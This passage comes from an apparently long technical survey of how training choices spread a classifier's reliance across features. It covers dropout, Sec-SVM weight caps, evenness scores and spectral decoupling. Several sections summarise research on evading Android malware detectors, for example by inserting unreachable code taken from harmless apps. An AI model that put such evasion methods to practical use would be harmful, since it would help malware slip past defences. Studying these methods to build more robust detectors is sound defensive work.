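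Features of unequal quality don't share equally. Suppose the alarm with one strong and nine weak sensors learns by least squares to output +1 for a fault and −1 otherwise, with unlimited data. If a sensor's correlation with the truth is $m$, dropout training gives it a weight proportional to

$$\frac{m}{1-m^2+p/(1-p)}$$

The correlation is 0.98 for the strong sensor and 0.2 for each weak one. Without dropout, the strong sensor's weight is 119 times as large as a weak one's. Deleting half the inputs reduces this to 9.2 times, but the nine weak sensors' combined weight is still less than the strong one's. As $p$ approaches 1, the ratio falls towards 4.9. An alarm with that ratio is right 96.8% of the time without tampering and 23.2% of the time when an attacker forces the strong sensor to be wrong. Even extreme dropout therefore leaves this alarm more dependent on its strong sensor than the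 3-to-1 weights would.

### Deleting the most helpful features

Random deletion usually removes features that hardly matter. Globerson and Roweis instead trained against an adversary that deletes the $K$ most helpful features in each example.

They started from the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. It uses the hinge loss, which is zero when the score in favour of the correct label is at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $[z]_+$ mean $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss after the worst deletion is

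$$\Big[1 - y\sum_j w_jx_j + s\Big]_+$$

where $s$ is the sum of the $K$ largest values of $yw_jx_j$, the contributions towards the correct label. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a squared-weight penalty. If a single feature supplies the whole score, deleting it leaves nothing. If $k$ identical features share the score, a fraction $1-K/k$ survives.

The difficulty is that $s$ changes abruptly as different features enter the top $K$, and checking every possible set of deletions would take far too long. A standard trick from optimisation rewrites the sum as a minimum:

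$$s = \min_z\Big(Kz + \sum_j \big[yw_jx_j - z\big]_+\Big)$$

Here $z$ acts as a cutoff. Suppose the contributions are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and $K = 2$. A cutoff of 3 gives $2\times3 + (5-3) = 8$, which is the sum of the top two, while a cutoff of 4 gives 9. Training can now minimise over the weights and the cutoffs together. Replacing each bracket with an extra variable and two linear constraints gives a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. This adds roughly one variable per feature per example, so Globerson and Roweis considered the method practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

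They tested it on 12 pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse, such as 4 and 9. They trained on 50 intact images of each digit, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from each test image. As more pixels disappeared, the error rate rose less for their method than for an ordinary support vector machine. The best $K$ was much smaller than the number of pixels actually deleted, because random deletions do less damage than the worst ones. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 missing pixels, performance improved only up to $K = 25$. The simulated adversary deleted the pixels that distinguish two digits, making an 8 look like a 5.

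They also trained spam filters on 50 emails each. The emails came from one public collection of 4,601, described by 57 features, and another of 5,000 from one researcher's mailbox, described by 185. On both, their method beat the ordinary classifier even when no features were missing. On the mailbox data, the advantage lasted until about 20 features were deleted, after which both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class. The improvement on intact emails suggests that the method helped partly by reducing overfitting to a tiny training set, as Globerson and Roweis thought possible.

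### When a squared-weight penalty is not enough

The method of Globerson and Roweis still used an ordinary squared-weight penalty. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, objected that such a penalty can leave most of the weight on one feature. If one feature equals the label, for example, a large weight on it fits the data so well that small weights on all the others barely worsen the fit. The penalty therefore spreads weight among equally good features, but not from a perfect feature to mediocre ones.

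Their alternative sets a fixed limit on every weight. Weights below the limit are not penalised, so training does not discourage the model from using more of the useful features. As before, the model must perform well after the worst allowed deletion. The user can also give each feature a value, and the total value of the deleted features must not exceed a set maximum.

Written out directly, this problem needs a separate constraint for every set of features that could remain after deletion. An email with 57 features, six of them deleted, needs about 36 million constraints. Dekel and Shamir used a similar trick to reduce the problem to a linear program whose size grows only with the number of examples times the number of features. This smaller program is exact when every feature is 0 or 1, and otherwise is an approximation with a known maximum error.

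In one test, they created 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20% of the labels, and added two features that were both exact copies of the label. Deleting one copy from the test data harmed neither their method nor a standard support vector machine. When they deleted both, the support vector machine's error rose to 47.7%, nearly chance, while their method's error was 22%, close to the best possible. The support vector machine could still identify the label from one remaining copy, but it had learned almost nothing from the 20 ordinary features.

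The test favored their method, because they had specified in advance that the two copies were ten times as valuable as the other features and had set the budget to cover losing both. Someone who doesn't know which features are suspiciously predictive can't do this. They also repeated the small-sample spam and digit tests that Globerson and Roweis had designed, and their method clearly outperformed both the earlier method and the ordinary classifier.

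Dekel and Shamir also considered features corrupted by random noise rather than deleted. If the noise averages zero, the errors from $N$ corrupted features partly cancel and their sum grows only as $\sqrt N$, while the evidence from intact redundant features grows in proportion to their number. With enough redundancy, a model that tolerates deletion can also tolerate this noise. The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the false values, because the resulting errors need not cancel.

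### Averaging over every possible deletion

Ordinary dropout samples a few of the possible deletions. Van der Maaten and colleagues instead calculated the average loss over all of them, as if each training example came with infinitely many corrupted copies. For squared loss, this gives the formula derived above. For some other losses the average has no simple formula, so the researchers minimised an upper bound on it.

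They trained on all 60,000 images in the MNIST digit dataset and randomly deleted pixels from the test images. With half the pixels missing, averaging over deletions improved performance by 40% for a squared loss, 47% for an exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss (the two-way cross-entropy described earlier). The logistic version also beat the worst-case method at every level of deletion, even though that method was designed for missing features. This is expected because the test deleted pixels at random, and training a model to handle the most damaging deletions reduces its accuracy in the much more common cases where those deletions don't occur.

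*Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) extended the averaging to support vector machines. The average hinge loss has no exact formula either, so the paper's algorithm repeatedly solves a weighted least-squares problem that approximates it. On the same digit test, the algorithm beat both the ordinary support vector machine and the worst-case method when more than 10% of the pixels were missing. Its advantage over the other averaging methods was largest when more than half were missing.

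These experiments are good evidence that dropout helps when inputs go missing. But in both sets of tests, the researchers chose the training settings separately for each level of deletion, using validation images with the same share of missing pixels. Someone deploying a model would rarely know that share in advance. The damage in both training and testing also consisted of setting random pixels to zero, so the tests provide little evidence about how dropout handles altered values.

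### Dropout as a game against an adversary

Random deletion may sound like a weak opponent, but it is the strongest one possible within certain rules. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, prove this for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. A statistician chooses the weights to minimise the expected loss, and an adversary tries to maximise it by multiplying each feature $x_j$ by a random number $\xi_j$. The adversary can choose how each number is distributed, subject to three conditions:

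- The numbers are independent of one another and of the data.
- Each has an average of 1.
- Each lies between 0 and $1/(1-p)$.

The theorem shows that the adversary's best choice is dropout noise, which sets $\xi_j$ to 0 with probability $p$ and to $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. Dropout training is then the statistician's best reply, and neither player can do better by changing strategy.

The proof relies on the loss being convex in each $\xi_j$, which means that its graph curves upwards. Moving probability from the middle of the range to the two ends, while keeping the average fixed, can only raise the expected value of such a function. The worst distribution therefore uses only the end points, and only one choice of probabilities gives an average of 1. The same argument works for each feature in turn.

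The result guarantees that if noise satisfying the conditions corrupts the training examples, the model's expected loss on them is at most its average loss during dropout training. This holds even if the data don't follow the assumed model. However, the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who looks at an input before deciding what to delete, coordinates deletions across features, or reverses a feature's sign. It therefore excludes the attacker who forces the alarm's strong sensor to give the wrong reading, since that multiplies the reading by −1. The guarantee also applies only to the expected loss, not to any particular prediction.

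### When dropout doesn't spread the evidence

In the alarm example, switching from least squares to logistic regression removes the benefit entirely. With unlimited data, dropout keeps the weights in exactly the same ratio as the log-odds, 4.60 to 0.41, whatever the deletion probability. Log-odds weights are best for any set of independent sensors, including those that survive deletion, so deleting sensors at random doesn't change which weights are best. The rescaling multiplies all the weights by $1-p$, which makes the model less confident but changes none of its decisions, so the alarm still copies the strong sensor.

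Dropout can change the relative weights in logistic regression when features carry overlapping information, because the best weight for one then depends on which others are present. But even then it doesn't treat all features alike. Wager and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the penalty in logistic regression:

$$\frac12\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2w_j^2$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of example $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the model's predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to the positive class. A feature adds nothing to the penalty on examples where it is zero, as when a word doesn't appear in an email. It also adds little where the model is confident, because $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ falls from 0.25 when $\pi_i$ is 0.5 to about 0.01 when $\pi_i$ is 0.01 or 0.99.

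A rare but decisive feature can therefore have a large weight with little penalty. Suppose a word appears in 1% of emails and the filter is 99% confident whenever it does. The approximate penalty is about 2,500 times smaller than for a word with the same weight that appears in every email when the filter's predictions are all 50/50. The large weight improves accuracy if the rare word is a reliable sign of spam, but a spammer who learns of the word can remove it.

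Wager and colleagues tested this with simulated data that contained 50 useful features, each active only 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. After training on 75 examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test examples with an active useful feature, compared with 66% for an ordinary squared-weight penalty. Over all test examples, many of which had no active useful feature, the figures were 55% and 53%. They add that a rare feature gets the exemption only if it also works together with other features to make the model confident whenever it appears.

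The formula is least accurate for very confident predictions, which matter most here. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, analysed the exact penalty and found a stronger tendency towards concentration. If only one weight is nonzero, the penalty stays below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) however large that weight becomes, but if two are nonzero, it usually grows without limit as both increase. They conclude that the penalty favours models with one very large weight even more strongly than a penalty on the sum of the weights' sizes does, though the latter is the standard way to produce sparse models.

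Suppose a model has a single feature, which is always present and has a huge weight. When that feature is deleted, the model gives each class probability 1/2, for a loss of $\ln 2$. This happens with probability $p$, so the penalty approaches $p\ln 2$, or 0.35 when $p = 0.5$. Now suppose the model has two features with huge weights that cancel out on some inputs. Deleting one of them on those inputs makes the model extremely confident for no good reason, and the loss grows with the weights.

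If the two features always agree, however, the model predicts 50/50 only when dropout deletes both, and the penalty approaches $p^2\ln 2$, or 0.17. Dropout in logistic regression therefore still favours spreading weight across features that never conflict, such as identical copies, but it discourages large weights on several features that sometimes disagree, as most real evidence does. Training minimises more than this penalty, so the final weights also depend on how well each feature fits the labels.

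### Deleting inputs and deleting hidden units

Dropout can also delete a neural network's hidden units, the internal features that each layer passes to the next. This prepares later layers for missing features, while deleting inputs prepares the model for missing pixels or words.

Most of the mathematics carries over to the last hidden layer, because the final step of a typical network is a linear or logistic regression on internal features. Blanchet and colleagues prove that dropout there is still the best reply to an adversary who corrupts those features under the same rules. They could find no general result for a network's inputs and offer only a rough argument for very small corruptions, in which they approximate each hidden unit's response by a straight line. Helmbold and Long likewise say that their analysis describes what happens at a deep network's output nodes.

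The justification for switching dropout off after training is also weaker in deep networks. Wager and colleagues show that in generalized linear models, predicting from the intact input gives the same decisions as minimising the expected loss over random deletions. Their proof requires the penalty to be independent of the labels, which isn't generally true in networks with hidden layers.

Deleting inputs has some experimental support in networks. Chen and colleagues added one hidden layer to their digit classifier, and training with deleted pixels reduced its errors when more than 20% of the test pixels were missing. Researchers also delete parts of images and mask words when they train much larger models, but these theorems don't cover such models.

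Deleting hidden units, on the other hand, doesn't necessarily make a network use more of its input. The rule that $k$ identical features divide the penalty by $k$ also applies to internal features, and a network can create identical ones by computing the same thing several times. The pneumonia detector could reduce the hidden-unit dropout penalty by detecting the hospital's metal token in ten separate units. Its internal evidence would then be spread evenly, but its decision would still depend on one small patch of the X-ray.

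## How do limits on weights and gradients spread the evidence?

Dropout discourages reliance on any one feature by making every feature unreliable during training. A designer can also leave the training examples unchanged and restrict the weights, either by adding a penalty to the loss or by capping the size of each weight. In linear models, this gives fairly precise control over how the evidence is spread. Deep networks have no single weight per feature, so the best-known method for them limits the size of the model's output instead.

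### Three penalties on two duplicate features

Suppose two features are exact copies and the model needs a total weight of 1 on them. Three common penalties score the possible splits as follows:

| Weights on the two copies | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights | Largest absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

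Penalizing the sum of absolute weights doesn't favor spreading weight across two identical copies of a feature, because the sum is the same for every split. In practice this penalty produces sparse models, because even a slight difference between the features favors putting all the weight on one. For example, if the second copy records the same signal at 90% of the size, it needs a weight of 1.11 to have the same effect as a weight of 1 on the first, so the penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the first copy. In the same example, penalizing the sum of squares still splits the weight almost evenly (0.55 and 0.50), and penalizing the largest weight gives both copies 0.53.

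The sum-of-squares penalty and the largest-weight penalty give different weights when one feature is much weaker than the other. If the second copy records the signal at a tenth of the size, the sum-of-squares penalty gives it a weight of 0.10 and the strong copy 0.99, while the largest-weight penalty gives both 0.91. The largest-weight penalty depends only on the largest weight, so raising the weak copy's weight to match the strong copy's doesn't increase it. Dekel and Shamir's fixed limit on every weight has the same effect.

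### Why the largest weight matters

The paper *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* connects the largest weight to sparse changes, which are large alterations of a few features. Let every feature lie between 0 and 1, and suppose an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x'$. The score falls by

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i-x_i') \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|x_i-x_i'| \;\le\; \max_i|w_i|\cdot\sum_i|x_i-x_i'|$$

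The last sum is at most the number of altered features. Each altered feature therefore lowers the score by at most the largest absolute weight, so an attacker must alter at least $s/\max_i|w_i|$ features to cancel a score of $s$.

The largest weight matters relative to the total, so halving every weight would not help, because it would halve the model's score as well. If the sizes of the weights add up to 1, the largest is $1/(Ed)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $E$ is Demontis and colleagues' evenness score. This equals $1/d$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if the model uses a single feature.

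The paper's training method, Sec-SVM, is a support vector machine with capped weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac12\sum_k w_k^2 + C\sum_i\big[1-y_is_i\big]_+ \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_k^{\text{low}}\le w_k\le w_k^{\text{high}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of training example $i$, $y_i$ is its label (+1 or −1), and $C$ sets how much errors count. The hinge loss still penalises any score below 1 in favour of the correct label. With a cap of 0.25, and ignoring the constant $b$, training has to find at least four contributing features to reach a score of 1.

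The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on a small batch of examples, moves any weight that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. This needs little enough computation to work on large datasets. The size of Dekel and Shamir's linear program, by contrast, grows with the number of examples times the number of features, which would be 300 million in the test below. A designer can also set tighter limits for features that an attacker can easily alter.

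### Capped weights against Android malware

The test case was Drebin, a malware detector that describes each Android app by yes/no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages or contains a particular web address. The researchers trained each detector on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative features, and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps.

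They then simulated an attacker who knows all the weights. Starting with the largest weight, the attacker adds features that make an app look harmless and removes ones that make it look malicious. The only restriction is that the attacker can't remove anything from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, because the app needs those entries to work.

The standard support vector machine's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were altered, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so changing one feature could lower the standard detector's score about five times as much. An older method, which averages 50 support vector machines that each use a random half of the features, had a largest weight of about 1 and was less robust than Sec-SVM.

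The caps also changed which features the attacker altered. Against the standard detector, the attacker most often added a text-message function that appears in only 2.4% of malware. Dropout in logistic regression can leave this kind of feature, rare but with a large weight, unpenalised. Sec-SVM gave nearly all features weights of similar size, so the attacker mostly had to remove features that are common in malware, which is harder to do without breaking the app.

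Without an attack, the averaged ensemble detected over 96% of malware. The standard detector came next, and Sec-SVM was slightly worse. The researchers also tried a version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which attackers can't remove, but it was much worse at detecting unaltered malware. No choice of weights helps if the attacker alters so many features that the malware's feature list is almost the same as a harmless app's.

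### Realistic changes to whole programs

That simulation edited lists of features rather than working apps. Other security researchers later attacked the standard detector and Sec-SVM by modifying the apps themselves. They copied slices of code from harmless apps into malware, behind conditions that are always false but hard for automated code analysis to resolve. The inserted code never runs, so the malware works as before, but the detector still counts the inserted code's features.

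In tests with a collection of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, an attack produced an undetected version of every malicious app that its code-analysis tool could process. Sec-SVM did no better than the standard detector. Inserting code to evade detection usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

Sec-SVM forced attackers to add more features. But a slice of code brings many features with it, and the apps that evaded Sec-SVM had similar statistics to those that evaded the standard detector. The lower bound on altered features is still correct, though it is a poor measure of the attacker's effort when one action alters dozens of features.

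Their figures also suggest that the caps can reduce performance more than the original test found. Before any attack, the standard detector caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). The researchers had chosen the cap so that performance, averaged over all possible thresholds, fell by no more than 2%. Such an average can fall only slightly even when performance drops sharply at the threshold in use. But the two detection rates weren't measured at an equal number of false alarms, so a different threshold might recover part of the loss.

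### Measuring how even a decision is

Simulating attacks on a nonlinear model can take thousands of steps per input, so a quick measure of evenness would be useful if it predicted robustness. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), Melis, Scalas and colleagues tested two. Both use the absolute contributions $r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_m$ of the $m$ features, sorted from largest to smallest. Let $F(k)$ be the share of the total that the top $k$ features supply. The cumulative score is

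$$E_1=\frac{2}{m-1}\Big[m-\sum_{k=1}^{m}F(k)\Big]$$

and the peak score, $E_2$, is the evenness score $E$ applied to contributions instead of weights. In other words, it is the average contribution divided by the largest. Both scores equal 1 when all contributions are the same size. When one feature supplies everything, $E_1$ is 0 and $E_2$ is $1/m$.

In the ten-sensor alarm, every reading is +1 or −1, so each contribution has the same size as its weight. If one sensor has weight 3 and the other nine have weight 1, the sizes add up to 12, and the top $k$ sensors supply $(k+2)/12$ of the total. These shares sum to 6.25 over $k = 1$ to 10, so $E_1 = \frac29(10-6.25) = 0.83$.

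| Weights, strong : weak | Strong sensor's share | Cumulative score $E_1$ | Peak score $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.60 : 0.41 (log-odds) | 56% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 3 : 1 | 25% | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 1 : 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The log-odds alarm always gives the same answer as its strong sensor, even though its cumulative score of 0.49 sounds moderately even. Adding features doesn't reduce this problem. If one of 1,000 features supplies 51% of the total and the rest share the remainder equally, that feature can outweigh all the others combined, but $E_1$ is still 0.49. The peak score is 0.002, which does reflect the imbalance.

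The peak score, $E_2$, can also mislead, because it depends on a single feature's size relative to the average. If one of 1,000 features contributes five times as much as each of the others, it supplies only 0.5% of the total, yet $E_2$ falls to 0.20 while $E_1$ stays above 0.99. It makes sense to report both scores, along with the largest feature's share.

Melis and colleagues computed the scores for five malware detectors on two collections of apps. Four were linear: the standard support vector machine, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression (least squares with a squared-weight penalty). The fifth was a support vector machine with a curved boundary. They estimated contributions with integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the score along a straight path from an empty app to the real one. In a linear model this gives exactly $w_ix_i$. They then attacked each app by adding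 more and more features, and averaged the detector's performance over the attacks to get a robustness score for that app.

The table shows the correlation between robustness and the cumulative score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none.

| Detector | Drebin apps (2010–2012) | Tesseract apps (2014–2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
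| Standard support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Curved support vector machine | 0.89 | 0.88 |

All the correlations are positive, but they vary widely. Melis and colleagues describe all the results as statistically significant, although some of the listed p-values for ridge regression on the newer apps are only below 0.1. The correlation also depends on the attribution method. The plain slope of the score, without the path or the feature values, is the same for every app in a linear model, so it can't distinguish between them. For the curved detector on the newer apps, the correlation with robustness using this slope was −0.78.

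One of the paper's examples is FakeInstaller, malware that secretly sends messages to premium-rate numbers. Both Sec-SVM and the curved detector caught it and gave weight to sensible features, such as permission to send text messages. In Sec-SVM, each of the ten most influential features carried about 3.5% of the total relevance. In the curved detector, the top ten features' shares ranged from 3.5% to 10.4%, and an attacker could disguise the app by adding fewer features than with Sec-SVM.

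Evenness is a less reliable guide to how many features an attacker must add when comparing different apps. Sec-SVM's decision on FakeInstaller had a cumulative score of 0.73, and an attacker had to add 31 features to disguise the app. Its decision on another malicious app from the Plankton family was less even, with a score of 0.63, but disguising that app took 39 added features. The number needed also depends on how high the classifier's initial score for the app was, which neither evenness score measures.

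### Gradient starvation in deep networks

Melis and colleagues suggest penalising uneven contributions during training, but did not test the idea. Deep networks pose an earlier obstacle, because training may never develop the second cue.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a simple case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. Once the network has learned the common feature, examples that contain both produce little gradient, so the network learns the rarer feature slowly.

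The later paper *Gradient Starvation* analyses the effect in very wide networks, whose outputs are almost linear in their parameters. It breaks down what such a network can learn into separate directions, each with a strength $s_j$, and writes $z_j^*$ for the network's response to direction $j$ at the end of training. If two directions overlap in the same examples and the first is stronger, then with the usual cross-entropy loss and squared-weight penalty,

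$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

Making the strong feature stronger reduces the final response to the weak one, even though the weak one remains just as informative. So starvation can be permanent as well as temporary. The features interfere with each other only because they appear in the same examples. The proof covers only two-way decisions and pairs of features, but the paper's experiments use ordinary networks.

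### Penalising the size of the output

The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the score. The loss for one example becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\frac{\lambda}{2}m^2$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the correct label and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy alone always rewards a larger margin, so a network can keep increasing its reliance on one strong feature. With the penalty, each example has a best margin. For $\lambda = 0.1$ it is about 1.63, which corresponds to 84% confidence, and for $\lambda = 0.01$ it is 3.36, or 97%.

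A single feature rarely gives every example that margin, because it overshoots on examples where it is strong and falls short where it is weak. Relying on it more would raise the loss on the examples that already overshoot, so any further improvement has to come from other features. In the paper's equations, the ordinary weight penalty makes the gradient from one example depend on what the network has learned from others, and the output penalty exactly cancels this dependence.

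In least squares, input dropout penalises the sum of the squared contributions, $\sum_i(w_ix_i)^2$, while spectral decoupling penalises the square of their sum, $(\sum_i w_ix_i)^2$. For exact copies of a feature, the square of the sum is the same however the weight is divided among them, so spectral decoupling does not encourage spreading weight across duplicates. It helps the network use features that carry different information and would otherwise be neglected.

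*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proves that, for a linear model on centred data, spectral decoupling is the same as whitening the data and then applying an ordinary squared-weight penalty. Whitening transforms data so that its features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Suppose one cue varies ten times as much as another, and the two are uncorrelated. The ordinary penalty for a given contribution from the smaller cue is 100 times the penalty for the same contribution from the larger one, but whitening makes the two penalties equal. The paper also finds that whitening makes linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal features, less vulnerable to shortcuts.

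The clearest experiment in *Gradient Starvation* used coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so no model could exceed 75% accuracy from shape alone. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but in only 10% of test images. A standard network reached 23.7% test accuracy. A network trained with spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

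The network still used colour. On coloured images with the digits removed, it followed the misleading colour as often as the standard network did, and both were right only 9.4% of the time. But it was much less confident, so when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. Training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%, less than the network could have achieved from colour alone. As with the ten sensors, the network became more robust by relying on a feature less than the training data justified. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions, so the result doesn't show whether someone who didn't know about the shortcut could find a setting that works.

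They also trained a network to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photos, so gender was a useful shortcut. The standard network was 94.6% accurate overall but only 40.4% accurate on its worst group. Spectral decoupling raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. This version of the method pulled the scores towards a chosen target for each class instead of zero, which meant tuning four settings. A competing method reached 87.8% on the worst group, but it needed gender labels during training.

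Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest feature is the right one, neglecting the others keeps a network from fitting accidental patterns, and a penalty that strengthens weak features removes this protection.

### Which cues networks prefer

Whether a network needs such a penalty depends on what it would learn otherwise. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial datasets with two features and varied both properties. Because relying on a predictive feature is not in itself a mistake, they measured bias by comparing how much each network and the statistically best classifier relied on the more available feature.

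When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When it was sufficiently more available, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. This bias increased with the number of layers. Linear models had hardly any, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce it. A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks showed the same difference between linear and nonlinear models.

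A feature can be more available to a network simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image, whose colours indicated the label. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. This may be one reason why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photo than the object does.

The amount of training data also affects which features a network uses. Marty and colleagues tested their compression theory on a partly synthetic benchmark, and as the training set grew, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicted. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that simpler image models tend to rely on low-frequency features (broad, smooth patterns rather than fine detail). It also notes that a bias towards simplicity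 usually helps models generalise, which is a reason not to suppress it everywhere.

A network may also have learned a cue that its final decision ignores. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits Shah and colleagues' paired images of digits and vehicles, where the networks' answers ignored the vehicle. The paper isolates the most important components of the trained networks and finds that they respond to the vehicle. If this is common, retraining only how a network combines its internal features may sometimes be enough, and that takes much less computation than training it again from the start.

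### Filtering out suspect image features

Two image methods discourage particular kinds of cue instead of limiting weights or outputs. Image networks often rely on texture, so they might classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces InfoDrop, which uses the fact that texture repeats itself. InfoDrop compares each small patch with its neighbours and is more likely to delete the network's response to patches that look like their surroundings, so responses to edges and corners mostly survive. After training, the researchers switch the deletion off and briefly retrain the network on intact images.

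A network trained on photos recognised 54.3% of sketches with InfoDrop, compared with 36.7% without it. InfoDrop also made the network more robust to noise, but accuracy on one kind of blurred image fell from 66.0% to 62.5% because blurring damages shapes. When Shi and colleagues strengthened the preference for shape further, accuracy on drawings and paintings rose and then fell. They concluded that networks need both shape and texture.

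Islam and Glocker (2022), in *Frequency Dropout*, instead apply randomly chosen blurring and edge-detecting filters to a network's internal features during training, so that it can't depend on one level of detail. On a set of small photos in 100 categories, the method raised a standard network's accuracy from 65.3% to 68.2% on clean images and from 43.7% to 48.1% on corrupted ones. Results across datasets were mixed. When the same kind of network was trained on one set of handwritten digits and tested on another, the method raised accuracy from 82.1% to 86.6%, but it lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 73.8% when the two sets were swapped.

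### Penalty strength and learning rate

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses how the strength of an ordinary squared-weight penalty affects a linear model's measured reliance on a shortcut. With a very strong penalty, this reliance approaches zero, but only because all of the model's outputs do. A fall in reliance can therefore only be interpreted alongside the model's accuracy.

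An explicit penalty may not be necessary. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training with larger steps makes networks less dependent on shortcuts. According to the paper, this is partly because, when a network follows a shortcut and its outputs are large, examples that fit the shortcut produce almost no gradient. Examples that contradict it produce a large gradient, which acts mostly on the part of the network that computes the shortcut. The same networks were easier to compress, which suggests that a network can rely less on a shortcut without spreading its computation over more of its parameters.

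## Which kinds of tampering and change does spreading fail against?

Most of the attacks described so far are sparse changes, which alter a few features by a large amount. An attacker can also make a dense change, which alters many or all features slightly, for example by adding faint noise to every pixel of a photo. Spreading evidence often makes a model more vulnerable to dense changes. Spreading can also fail when the data change or when many features go wrong together.

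### One large change or many small ones

A linear score over 100 features can concentrate its weight on one feature or spread it evenly. The concentrated set of weights gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the rest zero, while the even set gives every feature a weight of 0.1. The squared weights in each set add up to 1, so both weight vectors have length 1. The table shows how far an attacker who knows the weights can lower each score.

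| Change to the input | Fall in the concentrated score | Fall in the even score |
|---|---|---|
| One feature altered by 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Every feature altered by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Altering one evenly weighted feature by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01, but a hundred such alterations lower it by 1.

These falls matter only relative to the score. If all 100 features are exact copies with the value 1, the even score is 10 and the concentrated score is 1. The dense change then removes a tenth of either score, so spreading does no harm. If instead the first feature is 1 and each of the others is 0.1, the even score is 1.09, and the dense change removes nearly all of it, while the concentrated score only falls from 1 to 0.9. Spreading is therefore risky against dense changes when it adds features that are much weaker than the best one.

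### The penalty that resists each kind of change

If an attacker alters feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, the score changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. The largest possible change depends on what limits the attacker.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest change in the score | What to penalise |
|---|---|---|
| The sizes of all alterations add up to at most $c$ | $c\cdot\max_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | The largest absolute weight |
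| Each alteration is at most $c$ | $c\cdot\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | The sum of absolute weights |
| The alterations have a Euclidean length of at most $c$ | $c\cdot\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ | The length of the weight vector |

An attacker who can change the features by only a fixed total amount does best by putting all of that change into the feature with the largest weight. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the best attack changes every feature as much as the limit allows.

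Demontis and colleagues base this rule on a theorem by Xu and colleagues about linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. If no linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, training against the worst changes, with a limit on their total size across all training examples, is equivalent to ordinary training plus the matching penalty. Capping the largest weight, as Sec-SVM does, therefore suits sparse changes, while resisting a small change to every feature calls for the penalty that produces sparse models. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models, and adds that dense weights can be nearly optimal when the attacker's changes are limited in Euclidean length.

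Demontis and colleagues tested the rule on spam and on malicious PDF files, where attackers make sparse changes. Penalising the largest weight gave the most secure classifier on both. Their adjustable penalty is a mixture,

$$(1-\rho)\sum_i|w_i| + \rho\max_i|w_i|$$

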